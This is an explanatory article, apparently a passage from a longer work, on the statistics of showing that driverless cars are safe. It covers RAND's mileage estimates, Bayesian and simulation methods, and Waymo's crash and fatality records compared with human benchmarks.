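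At Waymo's pace in California in the third quarter of 2026, driving 275 million miles would take about two years, but driving 11 billion would take more than 80 years. A large fleet could drive enough miles to meet all three aims for crashes and injuries.

These figures use a fixed rate for human drivers, as if it were exactly known. Kalra and Paddock point out that the rate is uncertain and changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A test that took decades would end up comparing the car with drivers and human-driven vehicles from an earlier generation.

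### Deaths, crashes and small counts

The website Driverless Future published a critique of the RAND report, complaining among other things that RAND had counted deaths when it should have counted fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. In 2015 the United States had 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the test slightly longer, at 291 million miles, because fatal crashes are rarer than deaths.

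The critique's more important argument is that the rates of different kinds of crash are related. A car that has far fewer minor crashes than human drivers do will probably have fewer fatal ones too, so data on minor crashes from a few million miles already provide some evidence about deaths. Driverless Future concedes that the relationship may differ between driverless cars and human drivers, but says it is hard to see how a driverless car could do much better on injuries and much worse on deaths.

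A car could have fewer minor crashes than human drivers but more fatal ones. Most minor crashes happen at low speed, and a car that never gets distracted could avoid nearly all of them. The same car might occasionally fail to recognise a lorry across a fast road, as Tesla's Autopilot did in 2016. One such failure every 50 million miles would hardly change the car's crash rate, but if each one killed someone, its death rate would be nearly twice the human rate. Data on minor crashes are therefore good evidence about failures that cause both minor and fatal crashes, but poor evidence about failures that cause only fatal ones.

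Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND's formulas for estimating and comparing rates use the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection is correct. In the extreme case of a car that is 80 percent safer than people, the comparison formula gives a required test distance of about 177 million miles. That cannot be enough, because the failure-free test requires 275 million miles even with a perfect record. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. For a car that is 20 percent safer, the test involves about a hundred deaths, and the normal distribution works well.

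Young's method uses exact probabilities for zero to ten fatal crashes. The required distances are "only in the millions" of miles for fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China, but 1.9 billion for Sweden, where human drivers have so few fatal crashes that an autonomous fleet needs a much longer record to show that it has fewer. Young contrasts these results with the billions of miles in earlier studies, but much of the difference arises because the studies addressed different questions. RAND's 5 billion miles was the distance needed to detect a 20 percent improvement, while Young's criterion suits a fleet with few or no fatal crashes. For a fleet with none, RAND's figure was also in the millions. Young's method also counts only half the probability of the observed result, which lowers the multiplier for a clean record from 3 to 2.3. With RAND's human rate, this would reduce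 275 million miles to about 211 million.

### Representative driving, independence and software updates

All these distances assume that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will later drive. According to Driverless Future, interstate highways carried about a quarter of US traffic in 2015 but had only about 12 percent of fatal crashes. If a company drove all its 275 million test miles on interstates, an average human driver would have about a 24 percent chance of passing the same test, instead of 5 percent.

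The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If they come in clusters, failure-free records are more common than it predicts. Suppose fatal crashes always happened in groups of three on the same day. For a given crash rate, they would happen on a third as many days, and the tester would need three times as many miles without a fatal crash. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model such effects by letting the probability of a failure change after a previous failure.

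The most disputed assumption is that the software stays the same. In December 2025, members of a mailing list for safety engineers discussed the RAND study in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Koopman argued that every software update, which may come weekly, could invalidate earlier experience, as could every change in where or in what conditions the cars drive. Chambers went further, saying that changing one line of code or one parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours.

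On Chambers' view, road testing could never show that a regularly updated car is safe. If a fleet drove 4 million miles between weekly updates and the count restarted with each update, a week without deaths would only show that the death rate was below about 75 per 100 million miles, which is 69 times the human rate.

*Driverless Future*, by contrast, treats updates as a reason for optimism, because a company can correct a fault in every car at once after a single crash, and can ground the whole fleet if the fault is serious. A correction usually removes a known fault, but it can introduce an unknown one, and miles driven before the update provide no evidence about the new fault. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes a middle position, that past trends in reliability are useful but each software version still needs some road testing.

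Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher, agreed in the thread that the assumption that the car doesn't change is normally wrong. He defended the calculation because it gives the mileage needed under the best possible conditions, when all past driving is relevant. If a company's claim fails under those conditions, it will also fail under realistic ones.

### Testing before deployment and counting afterwards

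In the same thread, Derek Jones called RAND's 400 years "just silly" because RAND assumed a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that pace, the failure-free test would take less than six months.

Strigini replied that Jones was answering a different question. RAND asked how a company could show that a car is safe enough before the public uses it in large numbers, while Jones's fleet would already be on the road. Strigini compared this with aviation. Accident statistics show that most large airliners have been safe, but a regulator certifying a new type has to judge whether it will be one of the rare exceptions that kill many people before engineers find the fault.

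Jones is right that a large fleet collects evidence quickly, but the public bears the risk in the meantime. If Jones's fleet had ten times the human death rate, regulators would soon notice, but only because there would be about six deaths in the first month, compared with an expected 0.6 for human drivers over the same distance.

A company can limit this risk by expanding in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method by Bishop and others that uses the safe driving so far to calculate a cautious estimate of the chance of no failure over a limited future period. The fleet starts small, and the estimate for the next period improves as its record grows. At each stage, the company needs to show only that the next step is an acceptable risk, not that the car will be safe over billions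 of miles.

### Earlier limits from aviation

Peter Ladkin, who started the thread, was disappointed that RAND did not mention two 1993 papers on aircraft software that had reached similar conclusions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure.

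Butler and Finelli also examined a proposed shortcut of measuring how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its faults, then extrapolating. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of correction. At the fitted rate of a roughly fourfold drop per fault removed, about 23 corrections would meet the aviation target. But if each remaining fault causes failures a quarter as often as the one before, it takes four times as long to find, and the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

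Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much a clean record should change someone's mind. They applied Bayes' rule, here to a person's prior belief about the failure rate. For someone who starts with no useful knowledge, the probability that a system will run for a further time *t*, after running for a time *t*₀ without failure, is

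*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of no failure is therefore 99 percent over the next 10 hours, 50 percent over the next 1,000, and 9 percent over the next 10,000. A clean record is good evidence about a period much shorter than the record, but weak evidence about a longer one. Claiming much more than this requires other evidence.

Showing that failures are very rare is easier for cars than for airliners. At 25 miles an hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, roughly 270 times the failure rate of one per billion hours often required of aircraft systems. Car companies can also test far more vehicles than aircraft makers can. The 1993 arguments therefore apply in full to a small test fleet trying to show a very low death rate, but they do not rule out learning a good deal from a large fleet.

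### Adding prior evidence

Before a car goes on the road, its makers have tested the components, run simulations and perhaps added a simple braking system that engineers can check by conventional means. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) combine this knowledge with road mileage using a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

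An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. Zhao and colleagues instead ask the assessor for the probability, θ, that the car already meets an ambitious goal, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result.

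When there have been no deaths, the least favourable case contains only two kinds of car. With probability θ, the car just meets the goal and has a death rate of ε. Otherwise its rate is just above the human rate *p*, so it is unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable car. The odds that it is the good car start at θ to 1 − θ, and *n* miles without a death multiply them by about *e*^((*p* − ε)*n*). A 95 percent probability means odds of 19 to 1, which gives

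*n* = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε)

| Prior probability that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed to match the human rate |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 95 percent | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 percent, and those for 50 and 95 percent follow from the same formula. Someone who starts out 50 percent sure needs almost exactly RAND's distance. Someone who is already 95 percent sure needs no road testing, which shows how much the conclusion can depend on the prior belief.

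A prior probability of 90 percent is difficult to justify. It could come from a company's history. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded on all of *m* earlier products, and nothing else is known, the probability of success on the next is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2), so nine successes out of nine would give 91 percent. But a company would have needed more than 27 billion miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that a single earlier car met this goal. In practice the prior has to rest mainly on engineering arguments, such as one based on a backup system simple enough to verify, and the assessor has to decide how often such arguments are right.

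A strong prior also makes a death more damaging to the safety case. If a company wants to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles and one person dies during the test, an assessor who started with no preference among failure rates would need 1.15 billion miles in total. Zhao and colleagues' method, with a prior of 90 percent, would need 3.88 billion. Once someone has died, the least favourable assumption is that a good car almost never kills anyone, which makes the death strong evidence that the tested car is not a good one.

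Choosing cautious assumptions is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favourable belief for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, may be too optimistic for another, such as what the average rate is. Salako and Muhammad found a similar problem with incomplete records. A log might show that a safety monitor made four wrong decisions in 50,000 without recording whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger. Using such data in a way that seems cautious can still give a dangerously optimistic result.

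### How much old mileage is worth after a change

The same method can address the dispute over software updates by calculating how much farther a car must drive after one. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it matches the human death rate, given a prior of 90 percent. If the company then releases version B, the extra distance B must drive depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

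| Probability that version B is no worse than version A | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 |
| 99 percent | 19 million |
| 80 percent | 170 million |

The answer can fall anywhere between Chambers' position, that all the old miles are worthless, and the assumption that they all still count, and it depends heavily on the assessor's belief about the update. A doubt of just 1 percent makes a difference of 19 million miles, more than a quarter of the original test.

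At 80 percent, version B needs more miles than version A did, although B is probably at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had a direct reason to think A met the ambitious goal, but has only the weaker belief that B is no worse than A. If the engineering arguments also apply to B, the assessor should state a separate prior for it. An unchanged backup system is especially useful here because it limits the harm that a new fault in the network can do.

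Moving an unchanged car to new conditions raises the same question. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car tested in a city in winter that will now drive there in summer. In their example, difficult situations make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, so they assume a 90 percent probability that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the 10 percent probability that summer is more dangerous. The researchers leave software updates to future work.

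### Simulating rare failures

Even in a simulator, plain sampling, which means running ordinary traffic and counting failures, is slow when failures are rare. Suppose the true probability of failure per run is *p* and a researcher does *N* runs. The expected number of failures is *pN*, and this count typically varies by about √(*pN*). As a fraction of the count, the typical error is 1/√(*pN*). Setting this equal to a chosen relative error *r* gives

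*N* ≈ 1/(*p* × *r*²)

For a failure probability of one in a million and a relative error of 10 percent, *N* is 100 million runs, which would produce about 100 failures. This formula limits the error relative to the failure rate, unlike the absolute-error bound used for the roundabout test. RAND's formula for estimating a rate has the same form, with an extra factor of 1.96² for 95 percent confidence.

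Nearly all of the 100 million runs are uneventful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. It also makes the simulator harder to build, because recordings of ordinary traffic contain too few crashes to show how crashes happen.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator, then correcting for having done so. The estimate is

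estimated *p* = (1/*N*) × Σ *w*(*x*) × *f*(*x*), where *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

Here *x* is one run, and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. *P*(*x*) is the probability of that run in ordinary traffic, and *Q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered traffic. A run that the researcher has made 1,000 times more common gets a weight of 1/1,000.

For example, suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close on one run in 10,000, and the car crashes in 1 percent of these cases. If it never crashes otherwise, the probability of a crash is one in a million. The researcher alters the traffic so that half of all runs have a cut-in. Each of those runs gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there are about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimate is

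100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001

This is the right answer, with the same relative error of about 10 percent, from 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

In real traffic, many vehicles can cause danger in many ways. At each moment, Liu and colleagues' program multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. The program adds up these products for each vehicle and makes the vehicle with the highest total more likely to do something dangerous, while the others behave normally. The weight for the whole run is the product of the weights at each step.

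Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied this to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They say that importance sampling makes testing faster by orders of magnitude, but Autoware crashes so often that plain sampling would reach a relative error of 10 percent in about 33,000 simulated miles. For a car near the human rate of 3 crashes per million miles, plain sampling would take 33 million miles, so importance sampling becomes necessary.

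Liu and colleagues also tested 14 separate skills, such as responding to a cut-in or to a pedestrian crossing the road. Autoware passed six, and it hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of the cases without a marked crossing. For cut-ins, it avoided a collision in all 36 cases, which the researchers chose to cover different distances and speeds at a confidence level of 95 percent. To count this as a pass, they assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar cases they did not run. Without that assumption, 36 passes in randomly chosen cases would only show a failure rate below 8 percent. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that software lacks this kind of continuity, because a small change in the input can produce a completely different output.

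### Failures the simulator misses

Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many repetitions. A single estimate can still be badly wrong if the researcher has made the wrong situations more common. Suppose the car in the cut-in example also has a fault that causes a crash in one ordinary run per million, with no other driver involved, so the true probability of a crash is two in a million. The altered simulation has only 10,000 runs without a cut-in, so there is a 99 percent chance that this fault never appears. The estimate then stays near one in a million, and the researcher has no sign that half of the risk is missing. In the other 1 percent of cases, one crash with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 50 times the true value.

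Liu and colleagues' program faces this risk because it estimates the danger of each manoeuvre from how human drivers respond. Situations that are easy for people but difficult for a neural network, such as an oddly painted lorry, may therefore get no extra testing. The researchers adjust how strongly the program favours dangerous manoeuvres to limit the effect of errors in its estimates. They also cite a study in which over 90 percent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is typical, a test focused on aggressive drivers could miss many crashes.

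A simulator may be unable to produce some failures, such as those caused by low sun on a dirty camera, and weighting cannot correct for these missing failures. Autoware's tests covered daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, on roads with a 30 mph speed limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tests with real vehicles include physical effects that are often hard to simulate.

A simulator can be checked by comparing it with real roads. With simulated human drivers in all the cars, Liu and colleagues' simulation had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and a similar mix of crash types. This agreement is partly by design, because the researchers gave the simulated drivers lapses of attention and adjusted the frequency of different errors to match real crash statistics. The comparison also tests the simulated human drivers, so it provides little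 evidence about whether Autoware would make the same mistakes in the simulator as on a road.

Checking the simulator's predictions for a driverless car requires data on that car's real failures. RAND estimates that measuring a crash rate to within 20 percent takes about 51 million miles of driving if the rate is similar to that of human drivers, and a large fleet can drive that far. Measuring a death rate that precisely takes 8.8 billion miles, so nobody could confirm the simulator's prediction to that precision without doing the driving it was supposed to replace.

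The failure-free formula gives a rough limit on the risk that a simulation could miss. Suppose a simulation shows that a car's death rate from the causes it models is practically zero, and the car has driven 10 million real miles without a death. At 95 percent confidence, the death rate from causes missing from the simulator could still be as high as 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the total rate for human drivers. More real miles without a death would lower that limit, as would good engineering reasons to think that the missing causes are rare, but more simulated miles would not.

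Simulation can still find faults before they hurt anyone. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Autoware failed to get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. The researchers reported this to Autoware's developers, who fixed the problem without needing to know how often it would have happened on a real road.

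## What do the crash records of driverless fleets show?

Until recently, no driverless fleet had driven enough miles for its crash records to show much about injuries, but Waymo's now has. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car ("rider-only" miles) in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes this mileage with a list of crashes, and compares its crash rates with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

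| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 182 | about 1,023 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |

Waymo's rate is 82 percent lower both for crashes with injuries and for crashes with airbag deployments, and 95 percent lower for crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The figures include crashes that other drivers caused and count injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. The counts follow from the company's published rates and differences.

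The total number of crashes is much less informative. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, mainly because it had more cars on the road. Its crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may be because federal rules changed in June 2025 and no longer require companies to report many trivial contacts. Waymo's current data still includes very minor crashes. In 41 percent of the collisions between vehicles or with objects, the vehicles' speed changed by less than 1 mile an hour.

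### Can three crashes support a figure of 95 percent?

Waymo calculates its intervals with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events are rare and independent. A fleet that has three serious crashes may have been lucky. At 95 percent confidence, its long-run average over the same distance could be from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which is 85 to 99 percent below the 58 expected of human drivers. This range shows a large difference, but three crashes are too few to measure it precisely.

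The results for single cities are weaker. Waymo lists Atlanta as having 100 percent fewer serious crashes because its cars had none there, while human drivers would have had about two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none about 15 percent of the time. Luck is not a plausible explanation in Los Angeles, where Waymo had none and human drivers would have had about 11.

The rate of serious crashes has also stayed low as the fleet has grown. When Waymo had driven about 170 million miles, it had 92 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which also works out to about three crashes. The next 100 million miles therefore added few or none, while human drivers would have had about 20. The count could still rise, because Waymo classifies serious crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" until it has the report. The most recent crashes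 are the most likely to be missing.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways because its comparison covers surface streets. It then divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven.

Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate in two ways. It weights each part of a county by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, because crash rates are higher in the dense districts where its customers are. It also corrects for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which a federal study estimated at 32 percent of the total. Since only 68 percent are reported, Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by a factor of 1.47. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles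 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent below it instead of 82 percent. Waymo does not apply the correction to airbag or serious-injury crashes.

The published intervals account for random variation but not for errors in these adjustments. Waymo acknowledges that it has no simple way to put an interval on the 32 percent figure and that the true value may vary by location. The benchmark also does not account for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

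Waymo's cars are newer than most cars on the road, and newer cars have better safety equipment, which could also bias the comparison. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurance company Swiss Re. In that study, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the car explains little of the difference.

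### An independent count

Waymo chose the methods behind all of these comparisons, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It accounts for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the driverless total, whereas Waymo added missing crashes to the human total.

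The analysis began with 1,692 federal reports from all driverless car companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, disregarding any damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

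Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on similar roads in the same regions. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | 95 percent interval | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 0.75 to 1.56 | 4.63 |
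| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 1.01 to 2.30 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 0.43 to 2.53 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 0.44 to 13.0 | 3.48 |

The city intervals are Poisson intervals calculated from the counts. Waymo's rate in Austin is higher than the human rate, but it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate is only 35 percent lower than the human rate, and the upper end of the interval almost reaches the human rate.

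San Francisco is also where the two studies disagree most about human drivers, as their rates for injury crashes show.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars, to June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | Human rate in Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |

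In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark is 1.4 to 1.5 times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues, about what the correction for unreported crashes would produce. In San Francisco it is more than five times as high. Much of the extra gap probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly within the city and gave the most weight to the city's busiest districts.

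Waymo's benchmark is probably the fairer one for a fleet that drives mostly downtown, but it depends on a model of how risk varies from street to street. If the institute's human rates replaced Waymo's benchmark in these four cities, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 68 percent lower than the human rate with the correction for unreported crashes, and about 53 percent lower without it. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate under either benchmark, but the size of the difference depends a good deal on which one is used.

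Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81 percent. Waymo reported a similar reduction, 82 percent, but its rates for both groups were more than twice as high. The 0.28 figure is based on 14 crashes. The reports for seven others did not record whether anyone was hurt, and if all seven caused injuries, the reduction would be 72 percent.

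The researchers admit that deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. They checked their judgements against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68 percent of the crashes they marked "yes", 42 percent of those marked "maybe" and 16 percent of those marked "no". They also counted every "maybe" as reportable, which worked against Waymo. But the study is not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions.

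The researchers also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody in them, so some of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people at risk. But Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and the rate of airbag crashes is also 82 percent below the human benchmark, so empty cars cannot explain most of the difference.

A lower crash rate than human drivers is a modest standard in one respect, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating this average does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo likewise says its comparison does not establish whether its cars are safe enough.

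### The same record as a percentage of rides

If every ride is 5 miles long, the chance of an injury crash during a ride is 0.67 × 5 = 3.35 in a million at a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. At the human rate of 3.77, the chance is 18.85 in a million.

| | Share of 5-mile rides without an injury crash | One injury crash in how many rides | Injury crashes in 500,000 rides |
|---|---|---|---|
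| Waymo | 99.9997% | 299,000 | 1.7 |
| Human benchmark | 99.998% | 53,000 | 9.4 |

The human risk is 5.6 times as high, but the two percentages differ by less than two thousandths of a percentage point, and both round to 100.00 percent. A company with a poor record could use such a figure to look as good as one with an excellent record, and Waymo would gain nothing from using it.

Measured in nines, the gap between Waymo (5.5) and human drivers (4.7) is visible but looks small. It is much easier to grasp as the number of injury crashes in 500,000 rides, about what Waymo's fleet completes in a week. The passenger's own risk is lower than the injury-crash rate because the injured person may be in another vehicle or on foot.

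### Involvement and fault

All the rates so far count crashes involving a Waymo, whoever caused them. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, from Kai Williams and Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, examined the causes of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction, and in 12 more, someone ran into a moving Waymo.

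A car that brakes for no good reason is more likely to be hit from behind. If Waymo's cars did this often, other drivers would hit them from behind more often than they hit each other. Teoh and colleagues found no sign of that. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40 percent below the human rate, though with only 13 crashes the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Its rate of running into the vehicle in front was 91 percent below the human rate.

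Counting involvement avoids having to assign blame, which is a legal judgement and often disputed. But it can miss crashes that a driverless car helped to cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

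Waymo's comparison would leave out this crash both because it excludes freeways and because it counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. The contact rule is reasonable because police records don't list vehicles that made no contact, so the human benchmark leaves out similar cases. But if driverless cars are more likely than people to stop in dangerous places, the comparison misses a risk that is higher for them.

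### Has Waymo shown that its cars cause fewer deaths?

By October 2026, three people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, and the company did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a vehicle hit a stopped, empty Waymo from behind in a crash that involved at least five other vehicles and killed one person.
- In Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025, a Waymo slowed to turn into a car park and gave way to a pedestrian. According to the federal report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a motorcycle then struck its rear corner and the rider fell into the road, where a passing car hit him.
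- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a man who had walked into the street, and he fell into the path of Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* gives the company's account, which is that the car had slowed to about 5 miles an hour and the man struck its left rear.

Only the first two crashes happened within the 271.3 million miles. The Dallas crash happened after the period that figure covers, in a city it does not include.

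Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million. Scanlon and colleagues give the national human rate for 2024 as 1.20 per 100 million, from 39,345 deaths. Waymo's rate is lower, but with so few deaths, chance could easily account for the difference. To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, let *m* be the average number of deaths expected over this distance. The Poisson probability of two or fewer is

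*e*^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2)

Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *m* = 6.3. Dividing *m* by 271.3 million miles gives an upper limit of 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles at 95 percent confidence. That is nearly twice the national rate for human drivers, so the record does not show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths.

The fleet had almost reached the 275 million miles that RAND's failure-free test requires, but that test allows no deaths. With two deaths, the fleet would need a total of about 525 million miles, with no further deaths, to bring the upper limit on its death rate below 1.20 per 100 million miles. If deaths continued at the present rate, it would need about 1.6 billion miles.

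The national rate of 1.20 is also a poor benchmark for a fleet. It counts deaths, while a fleet's record counts crashes involving its cars, and a crash that kills one person can involve two vehicles. It also covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. On non-freeway roads in the regions they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, almost double the national death rate. At this rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6 percent. The evidence favours Waymo but falls just short of the usual 95 percent standard. The comparison is also rough, because the human figures come from earlier years and a different mix of cities.

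Counting only deaths that Waymo caused would give zero, with an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles. That limit should not be compared with the human figure of 1.20, which includes drivers who were not to blame. A fair comparison would need a human rate that also counts only drivers at fault.

Adding the Dallas death changes little. If the fleet drove about 4 million miles a week from June on, it had covered a total of roughly 360 million miles by the end of November, and three deaths over that distance give an upper limit of about 2.2. The count may already be out of date. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 in which a speeding driver hit a stopped Waymo and suffered life-threatening injuries. A fourth death would raise the limit to about 2.6.

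Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. Instead, it cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results, together with the large reduction in serious injuries, make fewer deaths likely, but they do not measure the death rate.

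### The New York dispute

In July 2026, the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans published a report on how driverless taxis would affect New York. Open Plans' press release, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, warned that the taxis might have serious crashes more often than the city's professional drivers. The report put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars, which include taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. According to Gothamist, co-author Kelly McGuinness argued that safety claims for driverless taxis rest on little evidence because the cars "just haven't driven enough".

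That argument applies equally to the report's own claim. City Journal, a magazine that favours legalising driverless taxis in New York, published the numbers in a reply.

| Deaths and serious injuries | Crashes | Miles | Per million miles | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities | 3 | 220 million | 0.014 | 0.003 to 0.040 |
| New York for-hire cars, 2025 | 16 | 1.75 billion | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.015 |

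The interval for the for-hire cars lies entirely inside Waymo's. Overlapping intervals don't always mean that a difference could be due to chance, but a direct calculation suggests that this one could be. Waymo drove 11 percent of the combined miles, so if the two rates were equal, it would have had three or more of the 19 crashes about 36 percent of the time. The report acknowledged that the data could not rule out similar rates. Changing Lanes also points out that one of the three crashes counted against Waymo was the San Francisco crash in which its car was empty and standing still.

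A more serious problem was that the report used two different definitions of serious injury. For New York traffic as a whole, it used a broad category that includes fractures and concussions. For crashes involving for-hire cars, it used the city taxi regulator's "critical" injuries, which must threaten life or be likely to cause long-term disability. As a result, about 1 in 13 of the crashes counted citywide were fatal (252 of 3,188), compared with 15 of the 16 counted for-hire crashes. Taken literally, the for-hire figures mean that only one crash caused a serious injury without also killing someone.

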